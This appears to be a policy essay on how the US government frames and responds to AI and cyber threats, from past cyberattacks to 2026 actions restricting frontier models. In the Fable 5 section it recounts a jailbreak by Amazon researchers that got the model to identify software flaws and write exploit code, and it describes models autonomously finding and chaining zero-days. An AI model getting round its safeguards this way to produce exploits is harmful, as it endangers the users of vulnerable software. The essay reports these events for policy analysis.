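Many public statements about AI fit this pattern. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* presents China as the main danger and argues that "America must lead". On the other side, an open letter of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. A statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of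 meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, warned that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and called for international governance.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied such statements more systematically. They collected 25 texts from US government bodies, from technical organizations and experts, and from CNN and *The New York Times*. They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and noted which codes appeared together.

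The study found two kinds of security argument in the government texts. Governments use threat arguments about an adversary to justify exceptional measures such as secrecy, and risk arguments about harm that might develop to support precautions such as safety margins. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, argued mainly from threat and referred to China 696 times. In its report, 10.7 percent of the codings were for "militarization" and 3.3 percent for "regulation". In Biden's 2023 executive order, the figures were 1.6 percent and 20.3 percent. Most of the technical organizations and experts, by contrast, treated humanity as the thing in danger.

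The two government documents differ partly because of their purposes, since an order that instructs agencies will naturally mention regulation more often than a report on military competition. The authors also suspected that officials under Trump preferred threat arguments and those under Biden preferred risk arguments, but they found the evidence inconclusive. Their counts cover what speakers said but don't show whether any audience agreed.

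A shared vocabulary can also hide disagreement between countries. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official AI policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025. They measured which terms appeared close together more often than chance would predict. "Safety" was linked most strongly with robustness and reliability in the American texts, and with health in the European texts. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was linked most strongly with stability. American and Chinese officials could sign the same declaration on AI safety while one side thought of reliable software and the other of social order. But the American texts included Biden's order, so they may be a poor guide to policy under Trump.

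### Where the prediction fails

A claim that humanity is in danger does not always lead to restriction. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Their companies went on building more capable models. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes a politician who praised the industry's voluntary rules seconds after raising the risk of extinction, and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. The signers may have been sincere, but they had asked only that reducing the risk be "a global priority", so governments could agree without doing anything extraordinary.

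National security can also be a reason for restraint. A government that fears terrorists will use AI to make a pathogen may require developers to limit what their models can do in biology. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that such a measure could protect other countries too, even if the government meant only to protect its own. Similarly, they argue that the United States might order better protection of a model's parameters to stop China from copying the model, which could also keep it away from criminals.

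To predict which measures a speaker will favor, it helps to know what they blame for the danger. If they blame a rival, developing AI faster at home looks like protection, but if they blame the technology itself, limits make sense even for a government that cares only about its own citizens. Either argument can support more state control.

Some speakers argue both that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that the United States should keep a decisive lead over China. The Cairo Review criticizes Anthropic for doing this. The more convincingly a company describes the danger, the stronger the American case for denying the technology to China becomes. Chinese leaders may then conclude that American labs already belong to a national security project and draw their own labs closer to the state. This is a real drawback, but it does not prove that combining the two arguments is wrong. As Aschenbrenner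 argues, a country could need a lead to have time for safety work. But a government that has justified a program by the need to win would find it hard to announce a pause.

### Is AI like a nuclear weapon?

People on both sides of the debate about speed draw comparisons with nuclear weapons. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission used the Manhattan Project as a model for building AGI first. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. He suggested that the United States could use its lead to create an international system for safer AI, possibly including China.

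The dispute is sharpest over chip exports. In January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Both men have commercial interests, since export controls deprive Nvidia of customers and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

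Huang is right that the comparison fits AI as a whole poorly. A nuclear weapon has almost no civilian use, while hospitals, schools and software companies use the same kinds of chips and models as armies. Inspectors can also measure and guard a stock of uranium, but a thief can copy a model's parameters and leave the original in place. The comparison works better for the supply of computing power. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and training a frontier model takes many thousands of them, so governments can restrict these chips in roughly the way they restrict enriched uranium.

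Accepting the comparison would make emergency controls easier to justify. Otherwise, chips would stay closer to ordinary trade policy, where officials can weigh security against sales. Trump was the most important audience. In December 2025, he had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a 25 percent cut for the government.

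## How have governments responded to major cyberattacks?

Governments have more experience with cyberattacks than with any of the other crises that might lead to a state AGI program. Officials have described cyberattacks as threats to the nation. In *US Cyber Command's First Decade*, Warner quotes Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, who warned in 2012 that coordinated attacks on power plants, water systems and transport "could be a cyber Pearl Harbor". But the US government has responded to large attacks mostly by creating agencies, setting security rules, imposing sanctions and indicting hackers. In the eight cases below, it never took over the company whose network or product the attackers had used.

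| Attack | Damage | Who got the blame, and when | US response within about a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, November 1988 | Thousands of computers slowed or stopped | A graduate student, within days | Emergency response team, indictment |
| Military networks, October 2008 | Malware on classified systems | An unnamed foreign intelligence agency, publicly in 2010 | Ban on external drives, order to create Cyber Command |
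| Sony Pictures, November 2014 | Thousands of computers disabled, data stolen | North Korea, in about four weeks | Sanctions, new intelligence center |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | North Korea, in seven months | Published rules on secret software flaws |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | About $10 billion | Russia's military, in under eight months | Sanctions |
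| SolarWinds, found December 2020 | Nine federal agencies and about 100 companies entered | Russian intelligence, formally in four months | Sanctions, expulsions, security rules for suppliers |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Main East Coast fuel line shut for about five days | The criminal group DarkSide, in three days | Binding rules for pipelines, law on reporting attacks |
| Salt Typhoon, reported in fall 2024 | At least nine US telecom companies entered | China, in about a month | Sanctions, security ruling for carriers |

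### From the Morris worm to Sony

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. According to *Internet Computer Virus* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, the first sites noticed it at 9 p.m. on November 2, 1988, and it had reached thousands of machines by early the next morning. It destroyed no files. Nobody knows how many computers it infected. The usual figure of 6,000 extrapolates from one university's estimate, and a Harvard researcher thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. Computer scientists, mostly at universities, wrote the fixes and cleared most sites within two days, while government staff played a small part.

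Within weeks of the Morris worm, the Pentagon's research agency set up the Computer Emergency Response Team, with a five-person center at Carnegie Mellon University and more than 100 specialists on call. The team could only make recommendations. Prosecutors indicted the worm's author, Robert Morris, in July 1989, and a judge sentenced him to probation the next year, according to PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony*. The government kept expanding computer networking after the attack, and a few months later the National Science Foundation was asking for proposals to run the backbone of a larger research network.

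The 2008 breach was more serious because it reached classified military systems. Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said someone in the Middle East had moved data between networks on a thumb drive, according to a timeline from CHDS, a homeland security center at the Naval Postgraduate School. The Pentagon banned external drives and collected thousands of infected ones. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but investigators did not definitively prove which country was responsible, according to Control Engineering's *Throwback Attack*. Some security experts quoted by SecurityWeek doubted his account because the malware was so simple.

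Lynn called the breach one reason for creating US Cyber Command, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered in June 2009. But the breach was a weak trigger at most, and may only have hastened a plan that officials already had. Warner traces the command back to a task force that the Pentagon created in 1998, and writes that the modest successes of two later units helped convince Gates to put them under one commander. The breach also did not put the military in charge of private networks. According to Defense One's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010), Lynn told reporters that the Department of Homeland Security would lead there and the Pentagon would support it.

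In November 2014, hackers disabled thousands of computers at Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. Sony told the FBI within hours. On December 19, the FBI blamed the North Korean government, citing similarities to code and network addresses from earlier North Korean attacks (U.S. Department of Justice, *Update in Sony Investigation*). President Obama promised a "proportional" response, and on January 2, 2015, he ordered sanctions. Officials said these were the first US sanctions over a direct cyberattack on an American company (Dwyer, *President Obama Sanctions North Korea After Sony Cyberattack*, 2015). In February, the administration created a center to analyze foreign cyber threats, with a planned staff of about 50 (Washington Times, 2015). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *History* attributes the center's creation to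 lessons from the Sony attack.

### From WannaCry to Salt Typhoon

WannaCry, ransomware that locked victims' files and demanded payment, forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. It spread through a Microsoft Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had discovered and kept secret for spying, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack tool. The White House blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017. A month earlier, it had published the rules officials use to decide whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for their own use, but the NSA could still keep such flaws secret.

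NotPetya appeared six weeks after WannaCry and used the same tool. Russian military hackers put NotPetya into an update of Ukrainian tax software, and it spread to multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. The United States and Britain blamed Russia in February 2018, and the United States imposed sanctions in March.

Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to network management software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company. About 18,000 customers installed the update. FireEye, a private security firm, discovered the operation while investigating a breach of its own network. In April 2021, the Biden administration imposed sanctions on Russia and expelled ten Russian diplomats. The next month, Biden ordered officials to write security requirements for software that the government buys.

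The Colonial Pipeline attack led to the largest change in domestic rules. The company shut its pipeline after ransomware reached its business computers, and gas stations in the Southeast ran out of fuel. A week later, 85 percent of Americans had heard of the attack, according to a YouGov poll cited by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. The Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, had relied on voluntary guidelines until then. Within three weeks it ordered major operators to report cyberattacks, and in July it ordered specific protections. In March 2022, Congress passed a law that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks within 72 hours. This is the clearest trigger of the eight, because officials imposed rules they had previously chosen not to impose, and the rules addressed the weakness the attack exposed.

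The United States reversed part of its response to Salt Typhoon within a year. This Chinese hacking group had collected call records from American phone companies and, in some cases, the content of calls and texts. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a company in Sichuan, and the Federal Communications Commission ruled that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks. The commission withdrew that ruling in November, under new leadership.

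### Did any government take over a company?

Most of these responses gave the US government only the two lowest degrees of control over companies. Companies had to report attacks, or meet security conditions if they wanted to sell to the government. With the pipeline rules, the government went further and told private operators how to protect their systems, but the operators still owned and ran the pipelines.

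The Ukrainian and US governments both intervened briefly in private computer systems in response to cyberattacks, but neither went on to run them. After NotPetya, Ukrainian police seized servers from the maker of the tax software used to spread it. In April 2021, during a wave of attacks on Microsoft's email software, the FBI got a court's permission to delete hackers' code from hundreds of American servers without first asking the owners.

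In 2011 the Dutch government took over the operations of DigiNotar, a hacked company that issued digital certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. The hacker had forged more than 500 certificates, including one for Google that the browsers of roughly 300,000 people, mostly in Iran, accepted. Dutch government websites also relied on DigiNotar, and the takeover on September 3 was meant to keep agencies working while they moved to other suppliers. DigiNotar went bankrupt later that month.

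The Dutch government depended on DigiNotar's service but no longer trusted the company to run it. After the SolarWinds attack, by contrast, US agencies could disconnect the software and SolarWinds could repair it. DigiNotar was also small, and the Dutch government wanted to replace its service safely and had no plan to build a state program around it.

### Why have governments held back?

Researchers usually ask why states have not retaliated harder against attackers. Their answers do not always explain why states have not taken more control of companies at home.

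None of the eight attacks is confirmed to have killed anyone, which helps explain both. Within ten weeks of the September 11, 2001 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people, Congress passed a law moving airport screening from private contractors to a new federal agency. The airlines stayed private, but the US government has not taken over even that much private work in response to a cyberattack.

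Private ownership limits government responses mainly in domestic policy. In 2012 the US Senate blocked a bill on security standards for critical infrastructure after business groups opposed it, even though its sponsors had made the standards voluntary. Companies and universities also had much of the expertise needed to respond to attacks, as the Morris worm and SolarWinds showed. A government takeover would have put officials in charge of systems they understood less well than the owners did.

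Slow attribution, or delay in identifying who caused an attack, only partly explains how governments respond. It can discourage retaliation, because a government that hits the wrong country may start a conflict. War on the Rocks points out that officials need to identify an attacker quickly and confidently to deter others. But the FBI named DarkSide as the Colonial Pipeline attacker in three days, and the government did not need to know who was responsible to tell pipeline companies to improve their security.

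Governments also value the same methods for espionage. In 2015, Chinese hackers took the personnel records of millions of federal employees and applicants. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said the United States would have done the same given the chance. Lonergan and Lonergan's *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* argues that secrecy, limited damage and intelligence value make cyber operations unlikely to escalate into larger conflicts. The aftermath of WannaCry suggests that a government that uses secret software flaws for spying also has reason to resist strict rules on them.

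Some of this restraint was deliberate policy. Warner describes a 2012 Obama directive that called for "the least action necessary to mitigate threats" and preferred defense and law enforcement. Kello's *Cyber legalism* (2021) treats the record as a failure because Western leaders keep warning about the gravity of attacks without solving what he calls their "punishment problem". American policy has since become more active. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes a US ambition to move beyond restraint and threats of action. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis warn in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that the stability so far depends on circumstances, and that cyber operations could invite war under different ones.

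### How does the public react?

Few real cyberattacks have hurt anyone, so researchers have used hypothetical ones to study what the public would support. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider recruited almost 1,100 Americans online and had each read about an attack on US infrastructure. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018) describes nine versions of an attack on a power plant, which differ in the means of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the result (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout).

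Survey respondents were less likely to support airstrikes in response to a cyberattack than to other attacks that did the same harm. Kreps and Schneider reported in Good Authority, a political science site, that 42 percent supported airstrikes after a hypothetical cyberattack that killed thousands of Americans, compared with 55 percent after a conventional attack with the same effect and 62 percent after a nuclear one. They suggest that people may find it hard to imagine a cyberattack on the scale of September 11. If so, support could rise after one happened.

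In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel to five groups, four of which watched realistic television news clips. Two groups saw a train derailment that killed seven passengers, caused by a cyberattack in one clip and a conventional attack in the other. Two more saw thieves steal tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards, again by either cyber or conventional means. The fifth group saw no clip. Everyone then rated their support for cyber and missile strikes on a scale from 1 to 6.

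People who viewed the deadly cyberattack supported strikes about as strongly as those who viewed the deadly conventional attack. Support was lowest among those who viewed the cyber theft, about 0.4 points below the deadly conventional attack group. Shandler and colleagues conclude that a cyberattack must cross a "lethality threshold" before people respond as they do to other terrorism. Anger explained much of the increased support for strikes, while anxiety and a sense of threat did not.

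But most of this result came from the British and Israeli respondents. Among Americans, support for strikes did not vary with the kind of attack, so the study is weak evidence for a threshold in the United States. The result also conflicts with Kreps and Schneider, who found a gap between cyber and conventional attacks even when thousands died. The two experiments used different scenarios and asked about different kinds of retaliation, which may explain some of the disagreement.

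Financial damage, as well as deaths, may raise support for retaliation. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) reports an experiment by the political scientists Leal and Musgrave in which respondents thought billions of dollars of damage justified the same retaliation as several deaths. They cared less about the attacker's motive or whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military.

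Americans are less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack when the attacker's identity is uncertain. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes an experiment in which 2,025 Americans chose between pairs of scenarios. For example, intelligence services might be 70 percent certain that China was responsible in one scenario and 40 percent certain that Britain was in the other. According to the resulting article, *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, uncertainty reduced support more when the suspect was an ally than when it was a rival. An administration might therefore win support for acting against China on weaker evidence than it would need against a friendly country.

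These experiments mostly asked about retaliation abroad, and people who support it may not want the government to control software companies. *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies* (Snider, Shandler and colleagues, 2021) addresses regulation more directly. In this study, 1,022 Israelis saw simulated news reports, and exposure to an attack raised support for strict cybersecurity regulation. People who saw deadly attacks tended to want the government to warn citizens, while those who saw nonlethal attacks gave more support to oversight.

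Americans were wary of emergency powers over AI before any such attack. Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that 85 percent of 1,509 adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 were at least somewhat concerned about cyberattacks that use AI. But *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, found that 45 percent opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, while 35 percent were in favor. The poll took place on February 25, 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so respondents may have been thinking about that case rather than a national emergency.

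### What would an AI-enabled attack have to change?

Governments might respond to an AI-enabled attack as they have to earlier cyberattacks. If hackers used a model to steal data from phone companies, for example, the government could again impose sanctions and write security rules. A different response is more likely if the attack kills people, moves faster than defenders can act or hits many targets at once, or if officials can trace it to one company's model.

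Deaths would create pressure for stronger action, but the government might direct that action at the industry that was attacked. After September 11, Congress put the federal government in charge of airport screening and left aircraft makers alone. If an AI-enabled attack shut down hospitals and patients died, Congress might put federal officials in charge of hospital network security. It would have less reason to take over an AI lab unless people also blamed the lab's model for the deaths.

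Faster attacks would make it harder for governments to wait for voluntary cooperation. Defenders took two days to clear most of the Morris worm, and the first pipeline security order came three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack. If AI agents could find a flaw and exploit it across the country within hours, officials would want the power to cut off a model immediately. Congress would have to act before the attack to grant whatever part of that power existing law doesn't provide, so an earlier, smaller incident might do more to expand state control than the disaster itself.

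An attack on many targets would strain the private firms that usually help victims recover. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) notes that American disaster relief relies on unaffected regions sending people and supplies to affected ones. An AI-enabled attack could leave few regions unaffected. Someone would have to decide which hospitals, banks and power companies got help first, and the government might use the Defense Production Act to make an AI lab help repair their systems before serving its other customers. The government would then be directing part of the lab's work, and might also push it to improve its defensive tools faster.

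A model from one company would also give officials someone to hold responsible. In the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, they knew that Anthropic had made the model and that it could cut off the hackers' accounts. But WannaCry and NotPetya used a tool identifiable as the National Security Agency's, and the agency kept its powers. SolarWinds was also identifiable and kept its business. A takeover is more likely if the government depends on a lab's model and no longer trusts the lab to control it, as happened with DigiNotar.

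If the attackers used an open-weight model, seizing the developer would not remove the copies others had already downloaded. A government might still take over a lab to get better defenses, but the takeover would not stop further attacks.

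## What did Washington do when AI models became able to find and exploit software flaws?

In the spring of 2026, AI models became able to find unknown flaws in major software and write the code to exploit them, which few human experts could do. The Trump administration reacted before anyone had used such a model in a major attack. Between May and August, it canceled one executive order, signed another, forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its own.

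### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine that ran it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

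Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to more than 50 organizations so they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase were among the first partners, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points. The announcement was good marketing, but the danger was real. Developers patched the flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux, and OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities, GPT-5.5 Cyber, which it also offered only to a select group.

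Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. By early May, the White House was also considering a plan for the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments use, Axios reported in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

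### One order canceled, another signed

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, with the heads of the leading developers beside him. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of them were already flying to Washington. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

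The draft would have required little of developers, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). They could volunteer their models for government review up to 90 days before release, and the text expressly ruled out licensing. But David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had called the president that morning and reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and slow American companies down. Other Trump supporters wanted the government to go much further. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged the president to make testing mandatory.

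Frazier and Rozenshtein warned on May 26 that dropping the order would not keep the government out of AI. The two lawyers argued that, without an orderly process, officials would improvise under political pressure when a threat arrived, which they called "a recipe for overreach".

Trump signed a revised version on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The main change was a shorter review period, 30 days instead of 90. Much of the order concerns the government's own defenses. It also requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

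Section 3 sets out the process for new models:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
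3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Every step in Section 3 that involves a developer is voluntary. The section's last part provides that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot use Section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing system, but the section does not stop them from restricting a model under some other law.

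### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on Tuesday, June 9. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, went to the public. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a government letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either version. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

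The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. The podcast host Jordan Schneider said in *Emergency Pod* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the administration the day before the letter.

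Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop all new releases. The flaws that Fable 5 had identified were minor and already known. Anthropic did not object in principle to government power over releases, but it wanted Congress to create a transparent process for blocking unsafe models, with decisions based on technical facts.

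The company's later tests supported its case. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If those results are right, the order kept America's allies from using an ability that a Chinese company already offered. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government kept its evidence private. Gizmodo reported that in the same week, officials told the government's main AI testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to stop publishing its assessments, which made it harder for outsiders to judge who was right.

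*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump official, who could not tell whether hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security motivated the order. He found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep the British from using American models. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, replied in effect that Anthropic had described its product as a weapon until the government believed it. A group of security leaders organized by Alex Stamos asked the administration to reverse the order. Tech Policy Press reported alarm in foreign capitals about relying on American AI.

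On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both versions. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming work more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

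Anthropic also made promises that the government could not have required through export controls. It would give officials expanded early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and assign engineers to help test them. It would also form teams to work on priorities it shared with the government and set aside a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

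### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partially returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI had shown the model to officials beforehand, and they had asked it to start with a limited release. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration would approve customers case by case. The delay was meant to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model.

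OpenAI's own safety rules did not require such a delay. In the company's tests, the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that government control of access should not become the normal procedure, because it kept the best tools from users and network defenders. The company accepted the request anyway as the fastest way to a broad release, which the administration cleared on July 8.

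The framework Trump ordered in June was supposed to give developers a regular procedure. On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time but would not publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that only a select group of companies would learn the details.

Sources soon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the 30-day review, developers would have to keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so the government would learn little from the review about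 earlier stages of development.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, although a developer cannot recall one once people have downloaded it. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Schneider in June that the Fable order pointed to the opposite approach. If officials would not tolerate a jailbreak in a model that Anthropic could switch off, he could not see how they would permit an open model as capable as Mythos. The exclusion suggests that in August the administration was less worried about such models than its June order implied, or less willing to fight the companies that make them.

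In September, developers were still waiting for a usable definition of a new frontier model. One person told Axios that the government's definition was basically "you know what I mean". The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*, listed the questions the framework had left open.

### Licensing, a light touch or soft nationalization?

Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress report that calls the result de facto licensing. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did, because the president now decides which standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to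 "analyze and approve Fable 5", which supports Conner's argument.

Licensing best describes the control Washington had over AI models in June and July. The government had moved from being informed about models to setting conditions on their release. But it was using this power on a few companies without the rules that normally limit a licensing agency. A drug company knows what evidence the Food and Drug Administration wants and can challenge a refusal, while AI developers had no published standard to meet. Officials had also exempted a whole class of models.

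The comparison with licensing is weaker on speed. Drug approval takes years, whereas the public lost access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks and waited less than two weeks for GPT-5.6. Development continued in the meantime, and by October 6 Anthropic was offering security professionals newer models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of CSIS thought the executive order was light-touch and concluded that "accelerationists", who want AI development to go as fast as possible, were still in charge. The cut from 90 days to 30 after technology executives objected was good evidence for this. Mehta and Williams also doubted that the order would change much, because most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release.

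They were writing before June 12, when the administration imposed export controls ten days after Trump signed the order. Those controls went far beyond voluntary review, so the light-touch reading is wrong about how much control the government would exert. It has been more accurate about the pace of AI development, since none of the measures limited the size of a training run or the number of chips a company could use, and the August framework did not restrict open models.

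The government could still slow development indirectly, though the effects would take longer to appear than a delayed launch. McGuire feared that investors would stop paying for huge data centers if companies could not count on releasing the models they trained there. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, told Kahn's readers that Chinese-born researchers might leave American labs.

The Cairo Review described soft nationalization, in which officials, intelligence agencies, labs and cloud companies improvised decisions "in real time". This is the most accurate account of how the government acted. A call from Amazon's chief executive preceded the Fable order, and a call from Sacks preceded the cancellation in May. The article predicted that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" because the labs depend on them for computing power. It also predicted more formal authority after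 the Fable dispute, which has only partly happened, since the government now has a standing procedure but no new law behind it.

"Nationalization" is still too strong a word for this amount of control. For a few weeks, officials decided who could use two companies' models, but they did not choose what those companies built. Anthropic came closest to letting the state direct its work when it promised staff and computing power for government priorities, but it offered these itself and described the work as testing and security research. The Cairo Review argues that customers who fear Washington may cut them off have a reason to choose open models, particularly Chinese ones. American restrictions could therefore help Chinese developers win users even if they barely slowed American research.

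### Acting before an attack

The government treated Fable 5 more severely than it had treated products involved in cyberattacks, such as SolarWinds' software. Fable 5 was on the market for three days and had no known victims. It was also much easier to withdraw than ordinary software. Customers used it on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so one letter was enough to make every copy unavailable.

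The size of the danger does not explain Washington's responses well. Mythos Preview could find thousands of serious flaws, and it led to eight weeks of argument and a voluntary process. Amazon's report involved a few minor flaws, at least by Anthropic's account, and led to a worldwide shutdown within about a day. Officials may have had classified information that made the report look worse, and they also needed far less agreement to act on it. Trump wanted to sign an executive order in front of the industry, which gave the order's opponents time to lobby him, while the Commerce Department could send its letter privately.

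The government's speed had drawbacks. War on the Rocks argues that the government needed a trusted process for checking one company's claim about another's product, even if its technical case was sound. It also calls the legal basis unsettled, because export rules may not cover a foreigner's use of a model that stays on American servers.

### What did the PHP flaws change?

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. On October 21, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites could be repaired. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according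 to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of wider damage.

These flaws threatened far more people than the ones in Amazon's report, but no comparable restriction on AI models appears to have followed. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditor deadlines set in early December put into effect voluntary promises that developers had made in September.

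Restricting a model would have done little good in October, because the websites would still have needed repair and attackers could have used another model. AI had also helped the researchers find the flaws, so a broad restriction might have left the flaws undiscovered until an attacker found them. The near miss was therefore a better argument for giving defenders early access, as Project Glasswing had done, than for keeping capable models off the market.

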